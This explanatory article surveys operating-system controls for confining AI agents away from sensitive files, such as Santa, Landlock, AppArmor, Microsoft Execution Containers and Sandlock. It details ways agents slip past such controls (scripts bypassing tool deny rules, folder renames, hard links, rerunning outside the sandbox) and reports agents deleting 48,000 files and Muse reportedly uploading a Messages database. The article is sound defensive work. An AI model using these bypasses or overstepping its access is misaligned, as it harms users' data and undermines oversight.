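`IsPrefix` extends the rule to everything inside the folder. `AllowReadAccess` and `AuditOnly` are easy to get wrong because North Pole Security sets both to true by default. If the bookkeeper leaves out `AllowReadAccess`, Santa checks only writes, and the agent can read every ledger. If she leaves out `AuditOnly`, Santa logs violations without blocking them, so the rule might look finished even though it stops nothing.

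Santa can't express her whole table in one rule. `AllowReadAccess` applies to the whole rule, so every program on the list can both read and write, including the backup program. She could try adding a second rule that stops the backup program from writing. North Pole Security warns that if two rules have the same path, Santa applies only one of them, and which one is undefined, but it also states on the same page that Santa evaluates each operation against all defined rules. She would have to test the combination or accept that the backup program can write to Clients.

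Santa's paths are case-sensitive, so a rule for `clients` does not match a folder named `Clients`. If a rule's path contains a wildcard, Santa looks for matching files and folders every ten minutes by default, and no more often than every 15 seconds. A new file or folder is unprotected until the next check. The bookkeeper avoids this delay by writing the folder's path without a wildcard and using `IsPrefix`.

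North Pole Security markets the same kind of rule for protecting passwords and keys from AI tools. One recipe in its *Protect your most sensitive files* lets only the relevant command-line programs read cloud credential files, and the company states that this stops AI coding tools from reading them. The rule would stop an AI tool's own process from reading the files, but the tool could still run one of the permitted programs.

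ClearanceKit uses similar lists but has a wider set of built-in exceptions. Before applying any folder rule, it checks a global allowlist, which includes 34 Apple system processes such as Finder and Spotlight. It refuses access by default only inside protected folders. It has to allow access to paths that no rule covers, because a computer that blocked every unlisted file access would have trouble starting.

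ClearanceKit can also permit a program based on what launched it, which might let the Friday payroll script work. A match anywhere in the chain of launching programs is enough, so if the bookkeeper permits everything started from Terminal, she also permits an agent started from Terminal and all the scripts it runs. She would instead need to run the payroll script from a separate scheduling program and permit only what that program launches.

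### Open files, links, renames and copies

Blocking a program from opening a file does not affect files it already has open. Endpoint Security has no event for approving each read from an open file. It reports individual writes but does not let an extension refuse them, so according to Elastic, the extension has to remove write access when the program opens the file. If the agent opened a ledger before the bookkeeper turned on the rule, it can probably keep reading until it closes the file. She should quit the agent and anything it has started before she relies on the rule. Even then, text the agent has already read may remain in its saved conversations.

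A hard link is a second name for the same file. It can be in a different folder, so a program can use it to reach the file through another path. Endpoint Security requires approval before a program creates a hard link (Apple's *es_event_type_t*), and Santa blocks new ones to monitored paths. But Santa may miss access through hard links that existed before the rule. The bookkeeper can look for these with `find Clients -type f -links +1`, which lists every file in the folder that has more than one name.

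A symbolic link is a small file that redirects to another path. Santa compares its rules with the final path, after the redirection, so an agent should not be able to bypass the rule for Clients by putting a symbolic link to it in Downloads. However, a rule can fail if its own path contains a symbolic link. On a Mac, for example, `/tmp` is a symbolic link to a folder inside `/private`, so a rule for `/tmp` does not protect the files that appear there.

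Renaming a parent folder can defeat a path rule without touching the protected folder. If the agent renames Work to Old Work, the path to Clients changes and the rule no longer matches. Santa has had a setting for this, `ParentDirectoryProtection`, since version 2026.9. By default, Santa only logs such a change. It blocks the change if the administrator sets `ParentDirectoryProtection` to `enforce` and has turned off `AuditOnly`. The setting also covers cloning, in which the Mac's file system quickly copies a folder and everything in it. North Pole Security notes that stricter protection can also block legitimate tools that move whole folders, such as Apple's Migration Assistant.

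None of these measures protects a copy that a permitted program has put somewhere else. The agent can read the bookkeeper's nightly backup on the external disk unless a second rule covers it. The spreadsheet program can export a ledger to the Desktop, and an accountant may have emailed her another copy that is still in Downloads. A path rule covers only the files at that path, so she has to find the existing copies and decide what to do with each.

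### Controlled folder access on Windows

Microsoft Defender, the security software included with Windows, has a feature called controlled folder access that also checks programs against a list before they use protected folders. Microsoft designed it mainly against ransomware, malware that encrypts people's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. Ransomware does its damage by changing files, so the feature restricts changes.

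Controlled folder access limits which programs can change files in protected folders, but it does not stop programs from reading them. Microsoft's *Protect important folders with controlled folder access* states that programs missing from the trusted list are "prevented from making any changes to files" in those folders. *Customize controlled folder access* states that adding a program to the list gives it "write access". The options Microsoft describes for turning the feature on also concern only changes and deletions.

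An employee who works on Defender describes the mechanism in text/plain's *Defensive Technology* (2024). When an untrusted program tries to open a file in a protected folder, Defender's filter driver removes the write permission from the request. A read-only request has no write permission to remove, so it goes through.

Microsoft's consumer help page *Use controlled folder access* is misleading on this point. It states that the feature blocks unsafe apps from "accessing or changing files", so a reader could reasonably conclude that it keeps data private. The more detailed pages all indicate that it does not, which is consistent with how the feature works. The bookkeeper should therefore assume that an untrusted agent can read everything in Clients and send it elsewhere.

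The feature might not stop an agent from changing files either. Defender automatically trusts programs that are common and have no record of malicious behaviour. A popular AI agent may well qualify, and Microsoft notes that these programs do not appear in the list users can see. So the bookkeeper cannot tell from the list whether Defender trusts her agent, and she can remove from it only the programs she added herself.

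Scripting engines such as PowerShell are an exception, because Defender does not trust them unless someone adds them as allowed apps. If the agent tries to delete ledgers by running a PowerShell command, Defender may block the command even if it trusts the agent. This would be useful protection against accidents, although the agent could still delete the files another way.

By default, the feature protects Documents, Pictures, Videos, Music, Favorites and the corresponding public folders. Users can add other folders, and the feature protects their subfolders too. Microsoft's default list omits Desktop and Downloads, where many people keep tax returns and bank statements.

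Defender's developers have also had to deal with several ways around a simple list. Windows accepts different spellings of the same path, including network-style paths and shortened file names, and Defender has to recognise them all. A trusted program can load an untrusted add-on, so Defender may stop trusting a process because of what it has loaded. A program can also try to write to the disk directly without naming a file. text/plain reports that Microsoft engineers found that even `ping`, a tool for testing network connections, was setting off this last check. The alert correctly named the `ping` process, but the cause was an AMD graphics driver that opened the disk for writing while `ping` was shutting down.

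Other security products have rules with the same gap. Stormshield's *Controlling access to files* describes a rule that lets only legitimate applications modify Office documents and gives all other applications read-only access. Such a rule would protect the bookkeeper's ledgers from damage but not keep them confidential.

Some Windows products restrict reading as well. Jetico's *BestCrypt Data Shelter* describes one that lets only approved users and programs into protected folders, and the company advertises it as a way to restrict AI assistants. Jetico also claims that the product continues to enforce access control after a program has opened a file, which would go further than Endpoint Security permits on a Mac. No independent test of these claims appears to have been published.

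The bookkeeper could still undo the protection with one setting. Jetico's *Creating policy manually* explains that she can list trusted programs individually or choose "All signed programs". Established AI companies generally sign their software, so the second option would probably let her agent open the folder. She should list the programs individually, even though it takes longer.

### Encryption that only some programs can undo

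Another approach is to store the files encrypted and decrypt them only for permitted programs. A driver between the programs and the disk decrypts a ledger when the spreadsheet program reads it and encrypts it again when the program saves it, so the program needs no changes.

Callback Technologies' *Getting Started with the CBEncrypt Component* describes a component that lets software developers choose which folders to protect and which trusted processes can read decrypted data in them. The bookkeeper would need a finished product that uses this component.

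CipherTrust Transparent Encryption, a product for organisations from the security company Thales, distinguishes three kinds of access. In a sample policy in Thales' *Special Cases for CTE Policies*, certain processes get readable data, backup processes get encrypted data and all others get nothing. Applied to Clients, the policy would work like this:

| Program | What it gets when it reads a ledger |
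|---|---|
| Spreadsheet program | The ledger |
| Backup program | The encrypted file |
| AI agent | A refusal |

This suits the backup program better than simply allowing or refusing access, because the program has to copy files but doesn't need their contents in readable form. Thales' *Creating Policies* notes that an organisation can therefore send backups elsewhere while the data stays encrypted. If the bookkeeper's agent later searches her external disk, it finds only encrypted ledgers, whereas an ordinary path rule would have left readable copies there.

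The encryption product adds 4 kilobytes of its own information to each file. A backup must include this information so that the organisation can restore the file later, but the product hides it from programs that see the decrypted version. Thales therefore advises giving backup and restore programs a rule that lets them access the file without applying the key.

Encryption shares a weakness with path rules. Once the spreadsheet program has opened the ledger, it can save a copy in a folder that the encryption does not cover, where the agent can normally read it. The system must also still identify the calling program correctly, because it will decrypt the ledger for any program that it wrongly identifies as the spreadsheet program. Thales and Callback Technologies describe what their products are meant to do, but there seem to be no published independent tests of either product with an AI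 agent.

### App data in macOS 27

macOS 27, also called Golden Gate, has built-in protection for folders where apps store their own data. A sandboxed Mac app keeps its data in a container, which is a folder inside the user's Library folder. Apps from the same developer can also share data in a group container.

*TCC*, the macOS privacy system, already protected some of this data. *TCC and the macOS Platform Sandbox Policy* (2024) lists data managed by other developers' apps among the resources TCC controls. Before macOS 27, a program that tried to read another developer's container could trigger a dialog asking the user for permission. macOS now refuses by default without asking, but the user can allow access in the Privacy & Security settings.

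macOS decides access by the developer's Team ID, so programs from the same developer can still share data as before. *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* warns that other programs may fail in confusing ways, because the method for finding a group container returns a normal-looking path even if the program isn't allowed to open it. The system refuses access only when the program tries to use the path, and the user may think the data has disappeared. Backup programs may silently leave the data out.

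Administrator rights do not necessarily override this protection. In *Accessing preferences in another app's sandbox*, a developer testing a beta of macOS 27 could not change a screen saver's settings file from an installer, or from Terminal with `sudo`, the command for acting as an administrator. No permission dialog appeared. Quinn, the Apple support engineer, replied that he knew of no reasonable way to do it and suggested keeping the settings elsewhere.

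Many apps do not use containers. Browsers, for example, often store passwords, cookies and history in a folder called Application Support. Apple states in its release notes that XProtect, the built-in malware protection, may now restrict access to app data that malware commonly targets. In August 2026, an XProtect update added a list that appears to do this. The Eclectic Light Company's *What just changed in XProtect?* (2026) found eight apps on it: Chrome, Brave, Edge, Firefox, Discord, and the cryptocurrency wallets Ledger Live, Exodus and Wasabi.

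Like the bookkeeper's rule, each entry gives the path of a folder and the Team ID and signing identifiers of the code that may open it. Apple also excludes about half a dozen subfolders, some of which browsers use to communicate with other programs. The Eclectic Light Company inferred the purpose of the list from its contents and the release notes, since Apple had not explained it.

A user quoted in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* noticed that Terminal could no longer open Firefox's profile folder, although it could open the folder of a password manager called MacPass. The protection appeared to use the `com.apple.macl` label. The Eclectic Light Company notes that System Integrity Protection, which prevents programs from altering protected parts of macOS, also prevents them from removing this label. Some Firefox users complained about the restriction because the profile folder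 includes files that people are supposed to edit or restore by hand.

The user can make an exception for one program without granting it Full Disk Access. BrowserFairy, an app that opens links in a chosen browser profile, lost access to those profiles after the upgrade. BrowserFairy's *macOS 27* tells users to find the app under Files & Folders and turn on access for each browser they use.

These defaults should keep a newly installed agent from opening the bookkeeper's browser cookies, or her ledgers if she keeps them in an accounting app's container. They don't protect the Clients folder, because it is an ordinary folder in Documents and doesn't belong to any app. The release notes say that users can manage access to the data Apple protects, but they don't mention a way to add a folder to Apple's list.

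An agent without a bundle identifier may be harder to permit selectively. *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* reports that Apple's stopgap for such programs is temporary Full Disk Access. If the bookkeeper grants this so that her agent can read one browser profile, the agent will have far more access than it needs until she revokes that access.

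## Confining the AI process to the folders it needs

A folder rule names one folder and lists the programs that may open it. A sandbox does the reverse. It names a process and lists the folders that process may use, and the operating system refuses it everything else. The bookkeeper can draw up the list for her agent from the work she gives it, which is sorting email, renaming invoices and drafting letters:

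| Folder | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Downloads | Read, write and rename |
| Documents/Letters | Read and write, but not delete |
| The agent's own settings | Read and write |
| A temporary folder | Read, write and delete |
| System programs and libraries | Read and run |
| Everything else | Nothing |

The last row of the table covers Clients, her browser's cookies, her passwords and the backup disk, none of which is listed by name. This is the main reason to prefer a sandbox on a computer with many secrets. With folder rules, she would have to find each sensitive folder and list the programs allowed to open it, and the agent could read any folder she forgot. A sandbox lets the agent read a forgotten folder only if it is inside one she has allowed. For example, the agent can read the ledger her accountant emailed her, because that copy is still in Downloads.

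A sandbox also works better with unknown programs. The operating system passes a process's limits to its children, so it doesn't need to identify the programs the agent runs. Python, `rm`, a newly compiled program and a script the agent has just written all have the same limits as the agent when the agent starts them. The bookkeeper can still run her payroll script with the same copy of Python, because she starts it outside the sandbox.

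But a sandbox only limits agents that start inside it. If the bookkeeper opens her agent from the Dock instead of with the command that sets up the limits, or tries a second agent that has no sandbox, ordinary permissions apply and the agent can open Clients. A rule on the folder would block both agents. A sandbox is also little use against an assistant built into her spreadsheet program, because the limits would apply to the whole program. She can use a folder rule and a sandbox together, so that a request has to pass both.

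### Landlock on Linux

Landlock is a part of the Linux kernel that lets a process restrict itself. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, the kernel's documentation of the feature, explains that any process can use it, even without administrator rights. An agent can call it directly, or a small launcher can restrict itself and then start the agent. Suppose the bookkeeper has the same folders on a Linux laptop and uses a launcher:

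1. The launcher asks the kernel which version of Landlock it supports, because later versions can restrict more actions.
2. It creates a ruleset and declares the actions that the ruleset will control, such as reading files, listing folders, writing and deleting. The kernel will refuse these actions wherever no rule allows them. With one exception, it ignores actions that the launcher does not declare, so a kernel update cannot suddenly make an old sandbox stricter and break the program inside.
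3. It adds a rule for each folder, stating which of the declared actions to allow there. A rule covers everything beneath its folder.
4. It sets an attribute called `no_new_privs`. This stops the launcher and its children from gaining rights by running a program that an administrator has marked to run as another user. Without it, Salaün warns, such a program could become a confused deputy.
5. It calls `landlock_restrict_self`, and the kernel starts to enforce the ruleset on it.
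6. It starts the agent, which inherits the limits and passes them to every process it creates.

A process can't remove these limits once they are in place. It can add another ruleset, but the kernel then allows an action only if both rulesets allow it. An agent that follows instructions hidden in an invoice therefore can't lift its own restrictions, whatever settings it edits.

In shortened form, the main part of her ruleset looks like this. A working version would need a few more system folders.

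```
control  read, list, run, write, truncate, create, delete

/usr                                 read, list, run
/home/bookkeeper/Downloads           read, list, write, truncate, create, delete
/home/bookkeeper/Documents/Letters   read, list, write, truncate, create
```

Now the agent opens an invoice in Downloads, and a Python script that it has written tries to open a ledger:

| Check | `Downloads/invoice.pdf` | `Documents/Work/Clients/ledger.xlsx` |
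|---|---|---|
| Limits on the process | The agent's ruleset | The same ruleset, inherited by Python |
| File permissions | Allow, because the bookkeeper owns the file | Allow, for the same reason |
| Landlock rules along the path | The rule for Downloads allows reading | No rule for Clients, Work, Documents or any folder above them |
| Result | The kernel opens the file | The kernel returns a "permission denied" error |

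When the user starts the spreadsheet program from the desktop, it has no ruleset and opens the ledger as usual. If the agent starts the program, that copy inherits the agent's limits and can't open the ledger.

The policy lists Letters instead of the whole Documents folder because Landlock rules can only grant access. Within a ruleset, one rule anywhere along the path is enough to grant it. If she allowed Documents, no other rule in the same ruleset could block the Clients folder inside it. Salaün recommends attaching rights to folders as far down the tree as possible.

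The agent can delete files in Downloads because the bookkeeper lets it rename invoices there, and Landlock uses one right for both. She has withheld that right in Letters, so the agent can't delete those files. It can still overwrite a letter with an empty page, and programs that save by replacing the file with a new copy may fail there.

The exception in step 2 concerns moving a file to another folder or creating a hard link to it there. Landlock refuses both by default, even if the ruleset does not mention them. The launcher can allow them for particular folders by adding rules, but a file may not gain access rights by moving. This stops the agent from linking a ledger into Downloads and reading it there. The agent also has to copy an invoice from Downloads to Letters instead of moving it. A hard link that was already in Downloads would still work.

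Landlock leaves some other gaps:

- Files that the process opened before it restricted itself stay open, so the launcher should close anything sensitive first. A program outside the sandbox can also pass an open file to the agent.
- Landlock cannot yet restrict `stat`, which gives a ledger's size and date, or `chmod`, which changes its permissions. The agent could use `chmod` to make a ledger unreadable to the bookkeeper until she changes the permissions back.
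- Before the third version of Landlock, a process could empty a file that it had no right to write to.
- Before the eighth version, the limits covered only the thread that requested them and its later children. This doesn't matter for a simple launcher, but an agent that restricts itself after starting several threads could leave some of them unrestricted.

Salaün advises developers to apply whatever limits the user's kernel supports, and the sample code runs without a sandbox if the kernel lacks Landlock. That makes sense for a media player that uses the sandbox to limit damage from its own bugs, because otherwise the player wouldn't start. The bookkeeper would be better off with a launcher that doesn't start the agent when Landlock is missing.

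### AppArmor, SELinux and the macOS sandbox

With AppArmor and SELinux, an administrator writes the policy in advance and the kernel applies it however the program starts. Opening the agent from the desktop instead of through a launcher makes no difference. An AppArmor profile for the bookkeeper's agent might include these lines:

```
/opt/agent/agent {
  /usr/bin/python3*                             rix,
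  /home/bookkeeper/Downloads/**                 rw,
  /home/bookkeeper/Documents/**                 rw,
  deny /home/bookkeeper/Documents/Work/Clients/** rw,
}
```

Unlike Landlock, AppArmor has deny rules, which override its allow rules. The administrator can therefore give the agent access to Documents and still exclude Clients. The letters `ix` make Python run under the agent's profile. With `ux` instead, Python would run without any profile, and the agent's scripts could read everything. AppArmor finds the profile by the agent's path, so an agent that updates itself into a new folder may also run unconfined.

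Under SELinux, an administrator could give the agent its own label and allow it to use only files with certain labels. A file normally keeps its label when it moves, so the agent still can't read a ledger that the bookkeeper moves from Clients to Downloads, whereas AppArmor and Landlock would treat the ledger like any other file in Downloads. But the agent also can't read an invoice moved into Downloads from another folder until somebody corrects its label.

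The Mac has two forms of sandbox. Under App Sandbox, the developer declares what an app needs and signs the declaration with the app. The app can then use its own container and files that the user picks in an Open dialog. This would suit an agent that works on one file at a time, but the bookkeeper can't impose it on somebody else's agent. The bookkeeper can instead start that agent with `sandbox-exec`, a command that runs a program under rules written in a text file. Apple marked the command as deprecated years ago and publishes little about its rule language. Several coding agents still depend on the underlying system, Seatbelt, because macOS offers no equally simple replacement for command-line programs.

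| System | Who sets the limits | When they apply | Excluding Clients from an allowed Documents folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock | The program or its launcher | When the program or launcher requests them | Not in one ruleset |
| AppArmor | An administrator | Whenever a program at the listed path starts | A rule that denies |
| SELinux | An administrator | Whenever the policy gives the program its label | A different label |
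| `sandbox-exec` | Whoever starts the program | Only when someone uses the command | A rule that denies |

On Linux, Landlock adds its checks to those of AppArmor or SELinux, so a process needs permission from each system that covers it.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) is an open-source library that lets developers write one policy for an agent that runs on Windows, macOS and Linux, instead of writing its limits separately for each. MXC turns the policy into the controls that each operating system has. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced MXC in June as part of a plan to build containment, identity and management of agents into Windows. MXC became generally available on 7 October.

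Developers and IT administrators write the policy. Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent needs to read and change the website's files and to read the production server's configuration, which it should not change. It may still try to edit the configuration because that looks like the quickest way to finish. Under the policy, the operating system should refuse the edit whether the model, a plugin or generated code attempts it.

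The bookkeeper has no IT department, so in practice her agent's developer would choose the policy unless the agent let her edit it. The part about files might read:

```
"filesystem": {
  "readonlyPaths":  ["/usr", "/System"],
  "readwritePaths": ["/Users/bookkeeper/Downloads",
                     "/Users/bookkeeper/Documents/Letters"]
}
```

A stricter sample on Microsoft's project page lets a Python command read the installed development tools and write temporary files, but blocks outgoing network connections and sets a 30-second time limit. These limits suit a single command, but an agent whose model runs online needs a connection.

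The agent can't change the policy because MXC applies it from outside. In the preview that Origin describes, a separate program reads the policy, chooses a type of container, translates the policy into that container's own controls and then runs the command with the limits already in force. The protection depends on what the developer puts inside the container, which can be generated code, plugins, tools or the whole agent. If only the generated code is inside, the agent's main process still has all the user's rights. The developer also has to store the policy where the agent can't write, or the agent could give itself more access for the next run.

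MXC relies on each operating system's sandboxing tools and can be no stronger than they are. According to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a developer's notes on the project, it uses Bubblewrap by default on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. Bubblewrap gives a process its own view of the file system, containing only chosen folders. On Windows, MXC uses a process container derived from AppContainer, Microsoft's existing sandbox for apps. The notes describe macOS as the weakest of the three, mainly because Seatbelt cannot restrict connections to particular hosts.

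During the preview, Microsoft warned that nobody should treat any MXC profile as a security boundary and that some automatically generated policies allowed too much. It removed the warning the day before the stable release. MXC had improved in some ways by then. For example, it could block listed paths on Windows, on some machines by temporarily adding entries to the files' access control lists. But according to the notes, no backend changed when Microsoft removed the warning, and MXC is best treated as a guardrail against accidents rather than a barrier to a determined attacker. A guardrail would still have been useful in the backup accident, since that agent was not trying to escape.

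An agent that is refused access may still be able to continue its task. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that agents will be able to explain which permission they lack, ask the user or an administrator for help where the system supports it, or choose a safe alternative. Millward lists OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw among the agents that support MXC, and says Claude Code will follow. According to the developer's notes, the developer could not confirm from MXC's code or documentation that Codex uses it.

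In October, Microsoft presented two other parts of its plan as still to come:

- **Identity.** Windows will let Microsoft Entra, the company's service for managing accounts, distinguish an agent's activity from the user's. An organisation could then restrict the agent without restricting the employee.
- **Central management.** Agent 365, Microsoft's system for overseeing agents, will let IT staff manage MXC containers on employees' computers, apply policies and monitor what the agents do.

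Some of the central management had reached preview by 18 November. Burgerhout (2026), in *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, describes how Intune, Microsoft's device management service, finds the agents on a company's computers. Approved agents run under Intune policies and MXC. If a computer has an unapproved agent, Intune marks the computer as noncompliant and Entra blocks its access to company data. The risk of losing access gives employees a reason not to start an agent outside the sandbox. However, cutting a computer off from the company's online services does not stop an unapproved agent from reading files already on the disk.

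### Sandlock

A policy written before the agent starts can't anticipate everything. For example, a coding agent needs the internet to install a package but may not need it to test the package, and the code under test could be malicious. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a Linux sandbox that can change its limits between these steps. Wang works at Multikernel Technologies, which publishes the software, and Zheng works at the University of California, Santa Cruz.

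Sandlock gives the kernel every decision that someone can make in advance and leaves the rest to a supervisor, a program that runs outside the sandbox:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which folders a command may read or write | The kernel, through Landlock |
| Which system calls to refuse in all cases | The kernel, through a filter called seccomp |
| Whether to connect to a particular host or web page | The supervisor |
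| Whether to start a program with particular arguments | The supervisor |
| Whether to keep the changes a command made to files | The supervisor records the changes, and the user or the agent's software decides |

When a system call needs the supervisor's decision, the kernel pauses the call and notifies the supervisor, which can allow it, refuse it or carry it out on the command's behalf. Santa and macOS work together in a similar way, but Sandlock's supervisor is notified only about calls that need its decision, and the kernel handles ordinary file checks alone.

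A program can try to evade this kind of check by asking to connect to a permitted address, then having another of its threads replace the address in memory while the supervisor is checking it. Sandlock prevents this by copying the address, checking the copy and using the copy to make the connection. It leaves file paths to Landlock, which doesn't have this gap. When Sandlock has to inspect a new program's arguments, it first freezes every process that could alter them, and it refuses the request if it can't.

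Wang and Zheng also warn against relying on a program's name, because a rule that looks for `curl` will miss a renamed copy. They treat a name match as a sign that the task has entered a riskier stage, and respond by cutting off the network for the rest of the run.

Sandlock can also hold back changes to files by redirecting writes and deletions to a separate area. The user or the agent's software can then apply the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. If the agent that deleted 48,000 files had been running this way, the originals would have survived until someone approved the changes. Sandlock cannot take back anything a command has sent over the network.

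Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, and all gave the expected result. Commands could read and write only where the policy allowed, could connect to a listed host but not to an unlisted one, and could not exceed limits on memory and the number of processes. In a chain of two commands, only the one with permission could read a private folder. The checks show that the rules work as written for ordinary requests, but none involved a program trying to break out.

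The overhead was small on a laptop-class processor with 8 GB of memory:

| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a trivial command | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times as long as Sandlock |
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the figure without a sandbox |
| Time within which Redis answered 99% of requests | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | About three times as long |
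| Typical network round trip through the supervisor | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs, with no supervisor |

Docker is a widely used system that packages programs in containers. Its startup time matters for agents because they may run dozens of short commands a minute. The extra 35 microseconds on a network message are negligible next to a request to an AI model, which takes at least a tenth of a second. The Redis result is less informative about files because Redis is a database that works mostly in memory and the test used only fixed rules, so the supervisor had little to do. An agent that rewrites thousands of files while the supervisor captures each change could be slower, but Wang and Zheng give no figure for that case.

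Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later and won't start if the kernel's version of Landlock is too old, which is better for the bookkeeper than running with weaker limits. Developers can add it to an existing agent by wrapping each command the agent runs, or by having the agent apply the fixed rules to itself after it starts. Wrapping commands requires fewer changes but leaves the agent's main process unconfined, so any file-reading function in that process can still open the Clients folder.

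### Permission rules inside the agent

Coding agents usually have their own permission rules, which the user writes in a settings file. A rule might bar the agent from reading the Clients folder, for example. The agent's own software checks the rule, typically when the model calls the tool for reading files. If the model runs a Python script instead, the script can open the file directly through the kernel, bypassing the check. Li, Huang and colleagues found this gap for file writes.

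Two leading coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, combine such rules with a sandbox from the operating system. Their defaults in early 2026 would have protected the bookkeeper's ledgers from changes better than from reading:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Optional | On by default |
| What it covers | Shell commands and the processes they start | Shell commands and the processes they start |
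| Where commands could write by default | The working folder and temporary files | The working folder and temporary files, or nowhere in read-only mode |
| What commands could read by default | Nearly the whole disk | Nearly the whole disk |

Open reading is convenient for programming, because compilers and other tools need files from all over the disk. But it also lets an agent working in Downloads run a command that reads every ledger in Clients, even with the sandbox on. Windows controlled folder access doesn't block reading either. Both products change often, so the bookkeeper should check the defaults for her own version and not assume that a sandbox keeps her files private.

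In Claude Code, she could add a deny rule such as `Read(~/Documents/Work/Clients/**)`. On its own, this rule applied to Claude Code's file tools but could not stop an arbitrary script from reading the folder. With the sandbox turned on, Claude Code also passed the rule to the operating system, which applied it to shell commands and any processes they started. She needed both the rule and the sandbox, and she also had to either turn off the option that let the agent ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox or refuse each request herself.

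Built-in rules can restrict some actions that a file sandbox can't. The kernel can detect a connection to the bookkeeper's email provider, but not whether the agent is reading a message or deleting one. If the agent has a separate tool for deleting messages, its own software can block that tool and leave the others available. But the rule applies only to the tool, so a script that can get the email password can still connect to the provider and delete the messages itself.

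## Asking the user to approve each program

Somebody has to write a folder rule or a sandbox policy before the agent starts, when the bookkeeper may not yet know which folders it will need. An operating system can instead ask her for permission when a program tries to open a protected folder. macOS has done this for years, and Windows has begun to do it for some AI agents. She doesn't have to configure anything in advance, but the safety of her files then depends on how she answers.

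### Consent and intent on the Mac

A Mac user can approve access to a protected file in two ways. One is consent, in which a program tries to open a file the user hasn't picked, and macOS shows a dialog with buttons to allow or refuse. The other is intent, in which the user picks the file or folder, for example by choosing it in an Open dialog, dragging it onto the program's icon or double-clicking it in the Finder. macOS treats that choice as approval and shows no further dialog.

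macOS has required consent for ordinary document folders since version 10.15, according to Apple. The protected places include Desktop, Documents, Downloads, iCloud Drive, and external and network disks. Anywhere else, only ordinary file permissions apply and there is no dialog. In a protected place, a program can open a file if the user has picked that file or its folder for it. Otherwise macOS checks the permissions of the responsible application, such as Terminal, and shows the dialog only if it finds neither Full Disk Access nor an earlier answer for the folder.

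macOS reuses the user's earlier answers, so a single click can matter for years. An agent that was given access to Documents to rename invoices still has that access when it later reads an email with hidden instructions. A refusal also lasts, so a program may keep failing long after the user has forgotten the dialog.

The two kinds of approval also differ in how much they cover:

| What the bookkeeper does | What the agent can then read |
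|---|---|
| Picks one invoice in an Open dialog | That invoice |
| Picks the Letters folder in an Open dialog | Everything in Letters |
| Clicks Allow when the agent asks for Documents | Everything in Documents, including Clients |
| Turns on Full Disk Access | Nearly everything on the Mac |

Access is safer when users grant it by choosing a file in an Open dialog, because they know which file they are choosing and why, and access can be limited to that file. But agents are useful partly because they find files without help, and an agent running in Terminal has no Open dialog. When it tries to open a path in Documents, the user sees a broader prompt, for access to the whole folder.

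If she moves Clients out of Documents to give the agent access to only one of them, she could make things worse on a Mac. A Clients folder directly in her home folder is no longer in a protected place, so any program she runs can read it without a dialog.

### When the settings are wrong

After answering a dialog, the user can change the decision in System Settings, where the Files & Folders page lists applications and the folders they may open. In 2026, Howard Oakley, who writes The Eclectic Light Company, showed that this page can be wrong, using a small app called Insent that he had written for the purpose. One of its buttons opens a text file from Documents without the user selecting it, which requires consent. Another asks the user to pick a folder first, which shows intent.

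Oakley pressed the first button, allowed the access, and then turned it off in the settings. The button stopped working, as it should have. He then used the second button and picked Documents himself. After that, the first button worked again, although the settings still showed the app's access to Documents as off. To remove the access, he had to reset all the app's permissions with a Terminal command and restart the Mac.

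So a user who picks a folder once can give an app lasting access that the settings don't show and that remains after the user switches access off there. One person tested this on one app, but the steps are ordinary and a user could easily take them by accident. If the bookkeeper turns off an agent's access to Documents, she should ask the agent to list the folder to check that it no longer can.

Tsai's *Reporting a Full Disk Access Bug to Apple* quotes a similar, earlier report from a user who updated a Mac to macOS Sonoma and found that apps could still read the Mail folder after losing Full Disk Access. The user told Apple in September 2023. Apple asked for videos and code, and later closed the case because it could not identify a security issue.

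The Full Disk Access list can also fail to show an app that the user has added. Tsai, who sells Mac software, still hears from customers with this problem. Resetting the app's permissions sometimes helps, but after a full reset the user has to grant its other permissions again. In the worst cases, Tsai reports, users have to turn off System Integrity Protection to repair the permissions database, or reinstall macOS. Developers cannot easily help, because an app can't reliably check whether it has Full Disk Access, according to advice quoted in The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2025).

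### Apple's warning about AI agents

On 2 October 2026, Apple told developers that it would make Full Disk Access harder to grant. It wrote that the permission largely sidesteps the usual privacy controls so that backup apps can work, but that some developers were using it in ways that exposed files, mail, messages and browsing history "without users' full knowledge and understanding". Apple expected the risks to grow substantially as AI agents became more capable. *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (Gruber, 2026) reproduces the announcement, which also mentions the other people in a user's conversations. When the bookkeeper lets an agent read her mail, for example, she exposes messages from forty clients who have not seen a permission dialog.

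Apple named no agent, but Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, thought the company was clearly responding to a dispute about Muse, Meta's AI agent. Jason Aten had written in the magazine *Inc.* that Muse read and uploaded his Messages database without permission. macOS protects that database, so Muse would have needed Full Disk Access. Meta said the user also had to turn on a separate Messages connector. Aten said he had explicitly declined to connect Messages but later found the connector turned on in Muse's settings. Heer concluded that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point, though Aten had not acknowledged doing so. Moren (2026), in *Apple is changing Full Disk Access in macOS*, found it unclear how Muse had gained access.

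If Heer is right, macOS did what it was designed to do, and the user had approved something much broader than he realised. Gruber thinks this is common. On an iPhone, a person can agree to everything an app requests and the app still can't read their email or iMessages. A Mac user who does the same gives the app access to almost the whole disk, and many people assume that Apple would not let them approve anything so dangerous. Gruber had no figures for this, and he asked Apple's retail staff whether complaints about agents were increasing.

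In *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*, Pogorelec (2026) connects the announcement with several cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic models gained access to outside organisations' systems. Those cases are weaker support for Apple's plan because the models reached other people's servers over the internet, which no dialog on a Mac would have stopped.

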